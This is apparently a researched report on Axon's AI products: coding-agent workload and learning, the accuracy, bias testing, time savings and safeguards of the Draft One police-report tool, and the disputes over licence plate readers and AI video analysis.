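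*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports something similar at an American technology company with about 200 employees, based on eight months of observation and interviews with more than 40 employees. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to other jobs, and ran several agents or chats at once. They also sent prompts during lunch and just before leaving their desks, so their breaks became less restful.

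Engineers there spent more time correcting code written by colleagues who were not engineers. Much of this happened in informal chats and favours, which a manager measuring output would not see. The study covered one small company and had no comparison group without AI. But staff there took on the extra work voluntarily, whereas Axon adds a compulsory minimum and a financial reward, so the pressure at Axon is unlikely to be weaker.

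The type of AI work matters as much as the amount. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. About 14% of those who used AI at work reported mental fatigue from using or supervising more of it than they could handle. People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work needed little. Burnout was 15% lower among people who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks.

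The survey collected people's own reports at one moment, so it can't show that supervising AI caused the fatigue. Several of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI and has little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. The results also help explain why managers and engineers can disagree so sharply about the same tools. Having an agent update 200 old test files spares an engineer a dull job, but supervising five agents all afternoon is tiring new work.

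Axon could find out which is more common by asking squads about their fatigue and hours as well as their savings. If Axon measures savings in calendar time, work that finishes sooner because engineers stayed later in the evenings would also count as compression.

### Do engineers still learn?

Coding agents can also stop engineers from learning the skills needed to supervise those agents. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers a short task that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

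The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants who had the assistant write everything learned least, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. The trial measured learning from a single short session with a chatbot rather than an agent. A graduate who works with agents for a year will see far more code than one who writes it all by hand, and might learn more. But an agent does more of the work than a chatbot, so the graduate has fewer chances to learn by struggling.

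This complicates Axon's barbell hiring, because the company hires graduates partly to direct agents that Kunins himself calls "supremely confident whether they're right or wrong". To catch the agents' mistakes, a graduate needs the debugging skill that Shen and Tamkin found weakest in the AI group. The veterans can catch them for now, but they learned by writing and fixing code themselves. If Axon hires few mid-career engineers and its graduates learn slowly, it will have trouble replacing those veterans in ten years, and so will its competitors.

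The compression target makes this harder, because a graduate who spends a day working out why an agent's code failed, or a senior engineer who spends a day teaching, uses hours that the squad could have reported as a saving. Axon could exclude graduates' first year, and the hours colleagues spend training them, from the calculation. It would lose little by doing so, since new graduates are a small part of most squads, and squads would no longer have this reason to give agents the work that beginners most need to practise.

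## How accurate and accountable are Axon's AI-written police reports?

Police officers who use Draft One have much the same job as Axon engineers who use coding agents. They have to find the mistakes in a fluent draft that software wrote in seconds. Mistakes in a police report matter more than mistakes in most software. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) treats the police report as a foundation of the criminal justice system. Prosecutors use reports to decide whom to charge, and when defendants accept a plea deal, as many do, no trial tests the report's accuracy.

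### From body camera to signed report

Draft One works from sound. It doesn't analyse the video, so a draft will leave out a knife on a table unless somebody mentions it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio to Axon Evidence, where software turns it into a transcript. The officer can ask for a draft about five minutes later.
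2. The officer picks one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The officer can type or dictate extra details. In May 2026, Axon added suggestions that AI generates from the transcript, to prompt officers for missing facts.
4. A large language model turns all this into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words. Where the audio lacks a necessary detail, the draft contains a gap marked "INSERT".
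5. The officer fills the gaps and corrects the text. The officer then types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

In 2024 the language model was OpenAI's GPT-4, working from instructions that Axon had written. Axon may have changed the model since.

Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and decide and, in noisy places, to repeat what people tell them. This gives the model more information, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the transcript. If an officer says on camera that a man is reaching for a weapon, the draft may report this as fact. Draft One supports only English, so officers who speak another language with a witness have to translate aloud, and any mistranslation can end up in the draft.

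### What errors have officers found?

In July 2026, Forbes published emails from police in Lafayette, Indiana, obtained through a public records request. The officers had tested Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in the boxes on a report, such as names and addresses, for seven months. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes several of their complaints, including that Form One got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because there was so much to correct.

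Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool so that it could give feedback before the wider launch. That is a reasonable defence of an unfinished product. But Lafayette was also an early partner for Draft One, and Axon published officers' opinions of that product. Its April 2025 post quotes one who said that Draft One produced a 25- to 30-minute report in a few seconds. Since Axon uses officers' early impressions in its advertising, their negative early impressions count too.

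Techdirt argues that if Form One can't copy a name correctly, nobody should trust Draft One to describe a whole police stop. The argument is weaker than it looks, because speech recognition often gets names and plate numbers wrong, while language models are good at summarising. Still, a name that speech recognition gets wrong can also end up in a Draft One report.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned in a 2024 white paper that speech recognition can also produce words no one said, and that the language model may then add errors of its own. Customers have described similar problems to Axon's critics. The ACLU cites reports that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and when radio chatter or other conversations interrupt. In Heber City, Utah, an officer turned into a frog in an AI-written report because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing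 in the background. The program may not have been Axon's, but any tool that relies on audio could make that mistake. An officer is much more likely to miss a wrong street number, or a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" but became an admission, than an error as obvious as the frog.

None of these complaints gives an error rate. To calculate one, someone would have to compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings. Axon is well placed to do this. According to Axon's *FAQ* (2025), its software compares drafts with submitted reports at participating agencies, removes personal details and summarises what officers changed. Axon could publish how often officers correct a name or delete a sentence. These figures would not include errors that officers failed to notice.

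### The bias test

Kunins told Kell that while developing Draft One, Axon found that the models sometimes wrote that a white subject "left the scene" but that a Black subject "fled the scene", even when everything else in the case was identical. Axon fine-tuned the models (trained them further on selected examples) to make the wording more consistent. An outside advisory council also makes recommendations while Axon designs its products.

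The difference between the verbs matters legally, because American courts can count flight from the police as one reason for suspicion.

This kind of test changes only the subject's race, so if Axon swaps "white" for "Black" in a case and gets a different verb, the subject's behaviour can't be the reason. The difference could still be due to chance, because a language model may describe the same case differently each time. If a model wrote "fled" in 10% of drafts about white subjects and 20% of drafts about Black subjects, Axon would need about 200 drafts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Kell's article gives no figures for how large the actual gap was before the fix or how much of it remained afterwards.

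Swapping one word also fails to test most of the ways race could affect a real report. Speech recognition may mishear some dialects more than others. Officers may speak differently to Black and white people, and a faithful summary would reproduce that difference. A model that Axon has trained to ignore an explicit racial label might still respond to a name or a neighbourhood. Researchers would have to compare drafts with recordings of real encounters to look for these problems.

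They would also need reports that officers wrote unaided, since those may be as biased or more so. Draft One has an advantage here because Axon can test a model thousands of times and retrain it, which it can't do with a police officer. But Axon has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because the new one may behave differently.

### Does Draft One save time?

Axon's best-known claim, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%, comes from police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a former police officer and now a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, thought the figure was flimsy because it relied on officers' own estimates. KQED reported in 2024 that Fort Collins also found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a saving of 65%.

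Comparisons like that can mislead even when the times are correct. By default, Axon blocks Draft One for felonies and arrests, which tend to need longer reports. In a department that keeps this setting, the average Draft One report would take less time to write than the average report written without it, even if the software saved no time.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, after a 17-minute training video, and 43 to write reports as usual. They used the department's records system to see when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports. The ranges below come from the study's standard errors.

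| Reports compared | Estimated effect of Draft One | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All, in minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All, in percentage terms | 2% faster | 20% faster to 20% slower |
| Under four hours | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | Less than a minute slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The first row shows the main analysis that the researchers had planned, but it is not very informative because a few reports that stayed open for a very long time distort the result. The second row is the most informative, since it covers every report and gives the extreme ones less weight. It rules out a saving anywhere near 82%. A further comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

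Axon has since told Proof News that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, based on the experience of many agencies. That is 22 minutes per report. Manchester's reports took about 55 minutes on average before the trial, so saving 22 minutes would cut that time by 40%, twice the largest reduction consistent with the second row.

The two sides may partly be measuring different things. Draft One writes the narrative, but officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence. If the narrative takes a quarter of the total time, writing it 82% faster would cut the total by only about 20%, and the trial's results only barely rule out a saving that large. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, instead thinks officers spent the time they saved on checking and correcting the drafts.

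Adams said on Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half the officers who used Draft One believed it had saved them time. The programmers in METR's first trial also wrongly believed that AI coding tools had saved them time. Barter told Proof News that Draft One requires less thinking, and that this feels like saving time. Making paperwork less tiring at the end of a 12-hour shift could be worth paying for, but a police chief who buys Draft One to get more patrol hours should measure whether it provides them.

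Two other trials were no more encouraging. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In England, Hertfordshire police tried a different AI tool for writing up interviews with victims of domestic abuse. It added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to Adams, and the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that its statements also contained invented facts and were harder to read.

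The Manchester officers were new to Draft One, and the trial took place in 2024. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the current version may well save time. Axon has thousands of customers and could run a much larger trial than Adams did, with random assignment and the same kind of time records. That would be much more useful than another survey of satisfied users.

### Do supervisors catch the mistakes?

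Axon also claims that Draft One improves the writing. In its 2024 study, Axon found that Draft One narratives scored significantly higher for terminology and coherence than those officers wrote themselves.

Adams and colleagues got a different result in 2026. They recruited 92 supervisors, who averaged 22 years' experience of approving reports, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, but nobody told the supervisors which. The AI-assisted reports scored about the same for overall quality but lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

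The accuracy result is suggestive, not firm. Its p-value was 0.038, but the researchers tested six aspects of quality. If Draft One made no difference to any of them, and the six were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in five. All six scores were worse for the AI reports, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects at once. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it matched the recording.

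The study's other findings matter more for oversight. Supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense because the software can't process visual information, but they approved about 22% of reports in both groups. The equal approval rates also weaken the hope Adams and colleagues raised in 2024 that better drafts might save time later because supervisors would send fewer back.

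That leaves most of the checking to the officer, who was there. But Adams argued on the podcast Just Science that officers may remember less of an event if they only review a report instead of writing it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said on the same podcast that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer in court disowning a report because AI wrote it. Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes or outline, let the software tidy them up, and then edit every sentence. This would probably help their memory, but it takes up some of the time that Draft One is supposed to save.

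### Who wrote which words?

Until December 2025, Draft One normally kept no copy of what the AI had written. The original draft disappeared once the officer had pasted the edited version into the report and closed the window. An EFF investigation in July 2025 found that an Axon product manager had told police this was deliberate, because Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

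Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The EFF replies that a word processor contains only the officer's words, whereas a Draft One report also contains the software's. If the report contains a false statement, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the software or the officer made it up. Without the original draft, the lawyer has only the officer's recollection. The EFF's argument is stronger. Keeping a few hundred words of text costs almost nothing, and Axon's customers already store far larger video files for years.

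Axon now offers a setting that saves the original AI draft. According to its guide, the feature supports new laws that require agencies to keep these drafts. The setting was still off by default in the guide's May 2026 edition. Axon says this gives agencies time to update their policies before turning it on.

Even with a saved draft, a reader can't fully separate the officer's words from the software's, because Axon doesn't store the details that officers type or dictate before the model writes. If a draft says that a driver smelled of alcohol but nobody mentioned alcohol on the recording, the officer may have added that detail or the model may have made it up. The audit trail shows that the officer added something, but not what it was. Axon could fix this by saving the officer's notes with the draft.

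The EFF also complained that departments had no practical way to list their AI-assisted reports. Lafayette police told it they couldn't produce one. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon has since dealt with much of this complaint. Its 2026 guide describes a report that administrators can run to see Draft One use across the agency.

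### Safeguards that departments can turn off

Axon gives each police department control over most of Draft One's protections.

| Safeguard | Setting | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps marked "INSERT" | Always on | An officer can delete a gap without filling it |
| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On by default | The department can allow them |
| Absurd sentences that the officer must find and remove | Department's choice | Finding them doesn't prove that the officer checked the facts |
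| Minimum share of words to change, from 10% to 40% | Department's choice | Moving words around counts, and the department can make it advisory |
| Signed statement | Always on | The department can reword it |
| Saved original draft | Off by default | Omits the officer's typed or dictated notes |

The absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels, are useful for catching officers who don't read the draft at all, but an officer can delete them and skim the rest. Officers can also copy up to half the draft out of Axon Evidence, in small pieces, before they have to sign anything. When a department creates a new user role, the default settings let people in that role draft from a transcript but not watch the recording. Unless an administrator changes this, they can't check the draft properly.

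Departments have used their discretion to disclose less. Tekendra Parmar's investigation for Mother Jones, covered in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), found that many departments trying Draft One were not telling readers that AI had helped write their reports, and that some had turned off the tools that would show it. The EFF also found that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that at least three times let officers get around the protections against submitting unread drafts.

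In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon responded to the EFF by pointing to Draft One's audit trail and to a disclaimer that reports carry by default. The audit trail is a real protection because it records each request for a draft and each signature. It also shows when an officer changes the incident type and tries again after the software blocks them. But defendants have to know the trail exists to ask for it. They would learn of it from the disclaimer, but an officer can delete the disclaimer before submitting the report.

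Axon could make the stronger settings compulsory, but it has a commercial reason not to. Departments pay for Draft One to save time, and every safeguard takes up some of the time saved.

### The Utah and California laws

Utah's *S.B. 180*, which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires a disclosure in any police report created wholly or partly with generative AI. The report's author must also certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy. Police departments must have a policy on AI, but the rules for reports do not require them to keep the original draft. Another Utah bill, *S.B. 205*, introduced in January 2026, proposed applying the same rules to other kinds of AI technology.

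California went further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. The law, State of California's *California SB 524*, requires police departments to:

- name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are true
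- keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report
- record who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The law also limits what companies such as Axon can do with the data, though they may still use it to fix faults, reduce bias and improve accuracy. It has already changed the product. The EFF warned in July 2025 that Draft One couldn't comply with the rule on first drafts, and Axon planned to release its storage feature that December. The feature is off by default, but the law now requires Californian departments to turn it on.

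Elsewhere, local prosecutors sometimes set the rules. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative that AI helped to write, though it said it hoped the technology would become reliable enough to accept. The ACLU opposes police use of these tools altogether.

Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, raises the ACLU's newest objection, that Axon sells many of the products that appear in the reports. A company could instruct its model to play down a Taser or leave out a licence plate reader. Stanley doubts that anyone is doing this yet, but he cites a precedent for the motive. Vigilant Solutions, a plate reader company now owned by Motorola Solutions, once advised police in a training slideshow to leave its equipment out of reports where possible.

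California's rule on first drafts wouldn't expose an omission like that, because the detail would be missing from both the draft and the final report. Someone would have to check the recording, and police don't always release it. The Johnson County sheriff's office in Texas used Draft One for part of its report on a search for a woman who had had an abortion, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. The AI-assisted part summarizes the deputies' discussion of the legal position in two sentences. The office has repeatedly refused to release the body camera footage, so outsiders can't tell what those sentences leave out.

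## Why are Axon's licence plate readers and AI cameras contested?

The Texas deputies had searched Flock Safety's network of licence plate readers. Flock is the largest company in the market for fixed readers, which Axon entered only in 2025. Plate readers record every car that passes, though most of the drivers are not suspected of anything, and critics worry about what officers can do with the records later. Most of the critics' evidence in 2026 came from Flock's cameras. Axon became part of the dispute when cities unhappy with Flock began turning to Axon instead.

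At the end of August 2026, a crowdsourced map showed more than 137,000 plate readers in the United States. Over 80% were Flock's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026). Axon and all other makers accounted for the rest, so a lack of scandals about Axon's readers is weak evidence that they are safer.

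### How a plate reader network works

Axon (2026) explained its readers in written testimony to Kentucky legislators, signed by its chief legal officer, Isaiah Fields. The basic steps are similar for other makers:

1. A high-speed camera photographs a passing vehicle, and software on the camera reads the plate number and the state that issued it.
2. The system compares the plate with watch lists, which police call hotlists. These include a national crime database and each department's own list of plates from open investigations. If the plate matches, someone at the department gets an alert and decides what to do.
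3. The system stores the plate, picture, time and place, even if the plate matched nothing. The department chooses how long to keep them.
4. Officers search the stored records, for example to find out where a car has been.
5. Departments can let one another search their records.

Matching licence plates helps police find a car they are already looking for. Most of the privacy dispute is about storage, which lets police look up the past movements of a car that nobody was looking for at the time.

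Charley Moore, the product manager for Axon Lightpost, described a case from the product's trial in a talk at Stanford, CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026). After a hit-and-run, the victims gave officers a picture of the other car. The officers put its plate on a hotlist and searched for places where Lightpost cameras had already recorded it. They used a traffic camera to watch it turn into a car park. They caught the suspect within 20 minutes of the first call and found $80,000 worth of drugs. One officer thought the case would otherwise have gone unsolved, because the driver wasn't the car's registered owner. The example, which Axon chose, shows why police want these systems.

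The networks collect a great deal of data. Hawley (2026), a Republican senator from Missouri, pointed out in a letter to Axon that Flock advertises more than 120,000 cameras and 20 billion scans a month. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day.

### Where do errors and abuse come in?

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts, because so few passing cars are on a police hotlist. Suppose a city's cameras read 100,000 plates, 20 of which are on the hotlist. If the system catches all 20 but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other cars, it sends about 50 false alerts, so 71% of its alerts are wrong. According to Hawley, one Californian police department found that 71% of its Flock alerts were wrong.

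Hotlists can also be out of date. If police recover a stolen car but nobody takes it off the list, a reader that works perfectly will still alert officers when the owner drives past. In Los Angeles, an audit found that officers had stopped 161 vehicles in two months because of incorrect stolen-car flags. The police department then dropped its Flock contract, Hawley wrote.

Investigators can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In Florida, investigators searched Flock's network for cars matching a description and arrested Lindsey Isaacs over a fatal crash. She spent 13 days in jail and faced eight felony counts, which prosecutors dropped seven months later. Isaacs told senators that Flock's picture showed her car far from the crash.

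Deliberate abuse mostly happens at the search stage. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer who allegedly looked up his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, typing "investigation" as the reason each time. A private citizen who looked up his own plate on a public website caught the officer, whom Flock's audit systems had missed.

Longer storage makes a search more revealing. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), an ACLU lawyer gave the Senate the example of a driver who goes to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting at a church every Tuesday evening. Anyone who noticed the pattern could guess that the driver was an alcoholic, and fear of this might stop the driver from going. If police delete records after seven days, a search finds one Tuesday visit, which could have many explanations. If they keep records for 30 days, it finds at least four. Short retention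 therefore protects habits better than it protects single trips, though an officer who searches every week can still find the pattern.

Marlow also argued that AI has removed a practical limit on surveillance. Nobody could read billions of scans by hand, but software can quickly find the cars that were at a particular political event. He gave no example of police doing this, but the concern is reasonable because such a search takes a department very little effort.

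### How did the dispute reach Axon?

In March 2026, the Denver mayor's administration picked Axon to replace Flock, after criticism that federal immigration authorities might get access to Flock's database. Axios' *Denver's proposed license plate reader company has ties to DHS* (2026) then reported that Axon had a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). This was awkward for city leaders who had publicly denounced ICE, although a contract doesn't by itself give the department access to Denver's records.

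In April, the council in Inglewood, next to Los Angeles, unanimously approved spending up to $6.3 million on Axon drones, plate readers and body cameras, LAist reported.

By July, the security expert Bruce Schneier was questioning whether cities gained anything by switching. "I'm not sure it makes a difference", he wrote in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company* (2026).

By late August 2026, more than 50 agencies or communities had cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off cameras that year, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. On 13 August, Flock announced safeguards. It said it would cut its recommended retention period from 30 days to seven, lock out users whose activity looked abnormal, and require a case code for every search by the end of the year.

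Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, began investigating Flock on 26 August. Flock told Axios that it would answer his questions directly (*Scoop*, 2026). On 2 September, Hawley also wrote to Rick Smith with ten questions and twelve document requests. He sent similar letters to Motorola Solutions and Verkada, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

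All the abuses and errors Hawley cited in his letter to Axon involved Flock. He accused Axon of building the same kind of network but gave no example of anyone misusing Axon's. He asked Axon to count any such cases and state whether Axon, the customer or an outsider had discovered each one.

Hawley set a deadline of 16 September, and Axon doesn't appear to have published a reply. Its Kentucky testimony, dated the day before his letter, covers some of the same ground:

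| Hawley's question to Axon | Axon's testimony in Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Can customers search statewide or nationwide by default? | Sharing is off until two agencies agree to it |
| How long do you keep data by default? | Each agency decides; no default given |
| How many confirmed cases of misuse do you know of? | Not covered |
| Does anyone check the reason a user gives for a search? | Users must give a reason and choose an offence; checks not covered |
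| How accurate are your identifications? | No figure |
| Must every user have multi-factor authentication? | Each agency configures it |
| Can you track people biometrically? | The plate readers don't use face recognition |

The missing figures on accuracy and misuse matter most, because outsiders can't judge how well the design works from Axon's description alone.

Hawley invited Smith and the heads of the other three companies to a hearing on 23 September. None of them testified, and Axon did not respond to a request for comment on the invitation, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Marlow told the hearing that Flock's competitors, including Axon, were "nearly as bad as Flock and in some respects are worse". He gave no examples of Axon's conduct in his main argument.

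In an August poll, 41% of respondents viewed Flock's cameras unfavourably, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026). No federal law specifically governs how police use plate readers, though members of Congress have introduced several bills.

### The Los Angeles vote

In May 2026, Los Angeles city councillor Ysabel Jurado tried to stop Flock from expanding in the city. Her motion asked the police commissioners, who oversee the police department, not to sign new agreements with Flock or its affiliates, and directed the department to report on the city's existing Flock agreements, according to her office's *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Moves to Stop the Expansion of Flock Safety Technology* (2026). The request to the commissioners did not cover other companies.

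In September, the commissioners approved a three-month trial of Axon readers on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley, at no cost to the city. The plan was for 30 cameras, according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). If they scan as often as the average Flock camera, they will make about 15 million scans during the trial.

The council then nearly stopped it:

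- On 6 October, it voted 10–4 to take over the decision, which delayed the trial. *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reported that members were concerned about privacy and data collection.
- On 20 October, a council committee recommended a veto.
- On 27 October, the full council voted 9–6 for the veto. It needed ten votes, so the trial could go ahead, as Rainey (2026), in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, reported.

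Hugo Soto-Martinez, who led the opposition, wanted three safeguards first: an independent audit of how the police and outside agencies had used plate data, commissioner oversight of any data sharing, and tighter limits on how many staff could use the system. All three concern police conduct, which Axon leaves to its customers.

Traci Park, who opposed the veto, replied that the readers don't use face recognition, record sound or identify drivers. She also argued that the police need the technology because they are struggling to recruit and keep officers. John Lee, who also supported the trial, asked the commissioners to audit the results and confirm that safeguards are in place before any expansion, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026).

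Lee's audit would come after the cameras have been running for three months. That may be acceptable for 30 cameras if the city is willing to take them down. But removing equipment is usually harder than declining it, and a free trial gives Axon a good chance of a paid contract. Jany (2026) reports in *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* that the proposed agreement already has terms on data ownership, limited use and regular audits, but that it would also allow hundreds of readers. The 30 cameras may therefore be only a first stage.

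### Which abuses would customer control prevent?

Axon's main defence is that each police department owns its data and decides who else can see it. On Axon's August 2026 earnings call, Smith called the company's store of data "customer-controlled" and said Axon had earned trust by never treating that data as its own. In May, he had told investors that customers adopt Axon's AI quickly because they trust how the company builds it, so privacy is also part of the sales pitch.

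Smith was more conciliatory in August than the pitch suggests. He compared the opposition to the backlash against the first Tasers and said that "the critics aren't all wrong", Kell reported. Kunins told Kell that he works at Axon because he is a lifelong progressive. He sees the company's technology as a way to make both the police and the public more accountable.

Data ownership alone doesn't set Axon apart from Flock, which also says its customers own their data and decide who can see it. Any real advantage has to come from how Axon's system works.

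Axon's design is strongest at preventing unwanted sharing. One department has to invite another to share its data, and the other has to accept. At first, the invited department sees only scans that match its own hotlist. It cannot pass the data on, and the first department can withdraw access at any time. If this works as Axon describes, a forgotten setting won't put a city's records into a national pool.

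**Federal access.** Axon excludes federal accounts from data sharing and sends requests from federal agencies to the police department that owns the data. This blocks direct access, but a local officer can still run a search as a favour to a federal agent. A court can also order Axon to hand over data. Axon says it will warn the department first if the law allows.

Axon says it doesn't sell the data, or use it to develop products without the department's written consent. That promise is meaningful, and a city can write it into a contract, but the police give the consent and drivers have no say in it.

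**Personal searches.** Customer control offers much less protection against an officer who stalks a former partner, because the officer works for the customer. Axon makes users give a reason and choose an offence category before they search, which would have required one more click from the Milwaukee officer. Axon also keeps a log that nobody can alter. This makes abuse easier to prove, but a department is unlikely to catch it if it rarely checks the log.

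In Axon's account of the log, Fields wrote that the system requires a reason for every search, but that the log records the reason only "when configured". A city should make sure that its police department has turned this recording on.

Axon also lets departments remove officers' names and plate numbers from the logs they release. This protects drivers, because a published list of plates would reveal whom the police were investigating, but the same redactions would have prevented the discovery in Milwaukee. A city could protect drivers and still catch abuse by having an outside auditor read the full log. Flock's promised lockouts might have stopped the 124 searches much earlier, but Axon described nothing similar in Kentucky.

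The biggest weakness in the defence is that the police department itself may misuse the system. The police chief is the customer, so Axon's controls would help a chief who wants to keep every scan for years or track people who attend protests. Robles (2026), in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*, reported that Hawley criticised the makers of plate readers for relying on police agencies to police themselves.

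**Mistaken stops.** Ownership doesn't affect whether an alert is right. Axon has a person review each alert before anyone acts. This should catch a misread plate if the reviewer compares the picture with the hotlist, but it won't catch an outdated hotlist.

Fields also told Kentucky that Axon's readers are "not used to identify drivers" or to build a profile of anyone's movements. The second claim seems to conflict with Moore's hit-and-run case, in which officers looked up where cameras had already recorded one car. Most people drive their own car, so a list of its locations is a fairly good record of where they have been. Fields may have meant that the software doesn't produce such profiles automatically.

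A warrant requirement would deal with several abuses that customer control doesn't. At the Senate hearing, Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, proposed that officials should usually need a warrant to search old location data. An officer who wanted to search for a girlfriend's location 124 times would then have to lie to a judge each time. Whitney said the rule would not stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car.

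A warrant rule would make urgent searches harder, though. In Moore's case, police searched past locations during a 20-minute chase, which was too short to get most warrants. Without that search, they could still have put the plate on a hotlist and waited for the next camera to detect the car. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and officers might stretch it. On balance, a warrant rule with a narrow exception looks better than relying on each department to monitor itself, especially for searches that go back weeks.

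### AI on live video

Axon also sells AI that analyses ordinary video. Fusus, its control-room software, can search connected cameras for a make of car or the colour of a shirt, Moore said. This works on older cameras too, because a small box on the camera owner's network does the analysis. Police can give the boxes free to local shops, which sign an agreement on when officers may watch their cameras.

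Axon Vision goes further by looking for unusual events. On the May earnings call, Isner promoted it to businesses as "recognizing abnormalities as they occur", and Smith said it helps teams respond in time. Such a system could alert a control room to a fight or a person lying in the road before anyone called 911.

Detecting activity is less intrusive than identifying people, but an alert still sends an officer to a particular person. If the software treats standing around for long as abnormal, it will flag homeless people and teenagers more often than commuters. Staff could also follow someone from camera to camera by the colour of their clothes, then get a name if the person reaches a car with a readable plate. A buyer would need to know which events Vision flags, how often it is wrong, and whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

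Axon also announced more powerful body cameras, the Body 5 and Body 5 Pro, on 24 October 2026, three days before the final Los Angeles vote. Axon says they have 25 times the AI processing power of its earlier body cameras (EconoTimes, *Axon Says Body 5 Cameras Offer 25 Times the AI Processing Power*). Its Smart Detection tool analyses video from the older Body 3 and Body 4 after officers upload it. More processing power on the camera could let Axon do more of this analysis during an encounter, when it can affect what the officer does next.

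The Pro model has a lens that scans a driver's licence, checks whether it is valid and searches for warrants. Officers already make these checks, so the scanner mainly saves time. It could also lead officers to check more people, including passengers and passers-by, because each check takes little effort. Axon says it can send the information to Fusus, so cities should decide how long to keep these records as well as plate scans.

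Face recognition is the most sensitive use of a body camera. In 2019, Axon agreed not to put it on its cameras for the time being, on the advice of its former ethics board. Most of the board's members resigned in 2022 over a different product. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Two months later, Moore told his Stanford audience that Fusus, the control-room software, did not offer face recognition "today", but he was not talking about the cameras. EconoTimes does not mention face recognition in its account of the Body 5.

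False alerts would be a bigger problem with faces than with plates, because an officer can compare a plate with the hotlist one character at a time but has no equally simple way to check whether two pictures show the same stranger.

Axon plans to add more AI functions to the Body 5 Pro through the AI Era Plan as they become available. A camera that a council approves for translation may therefore be able to do much more a year later. Councils could prevent this by listing the permitted functions in the contract and requiring a new vote before the police turn on any others.

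## Could faster development make Axon's police products less safe?

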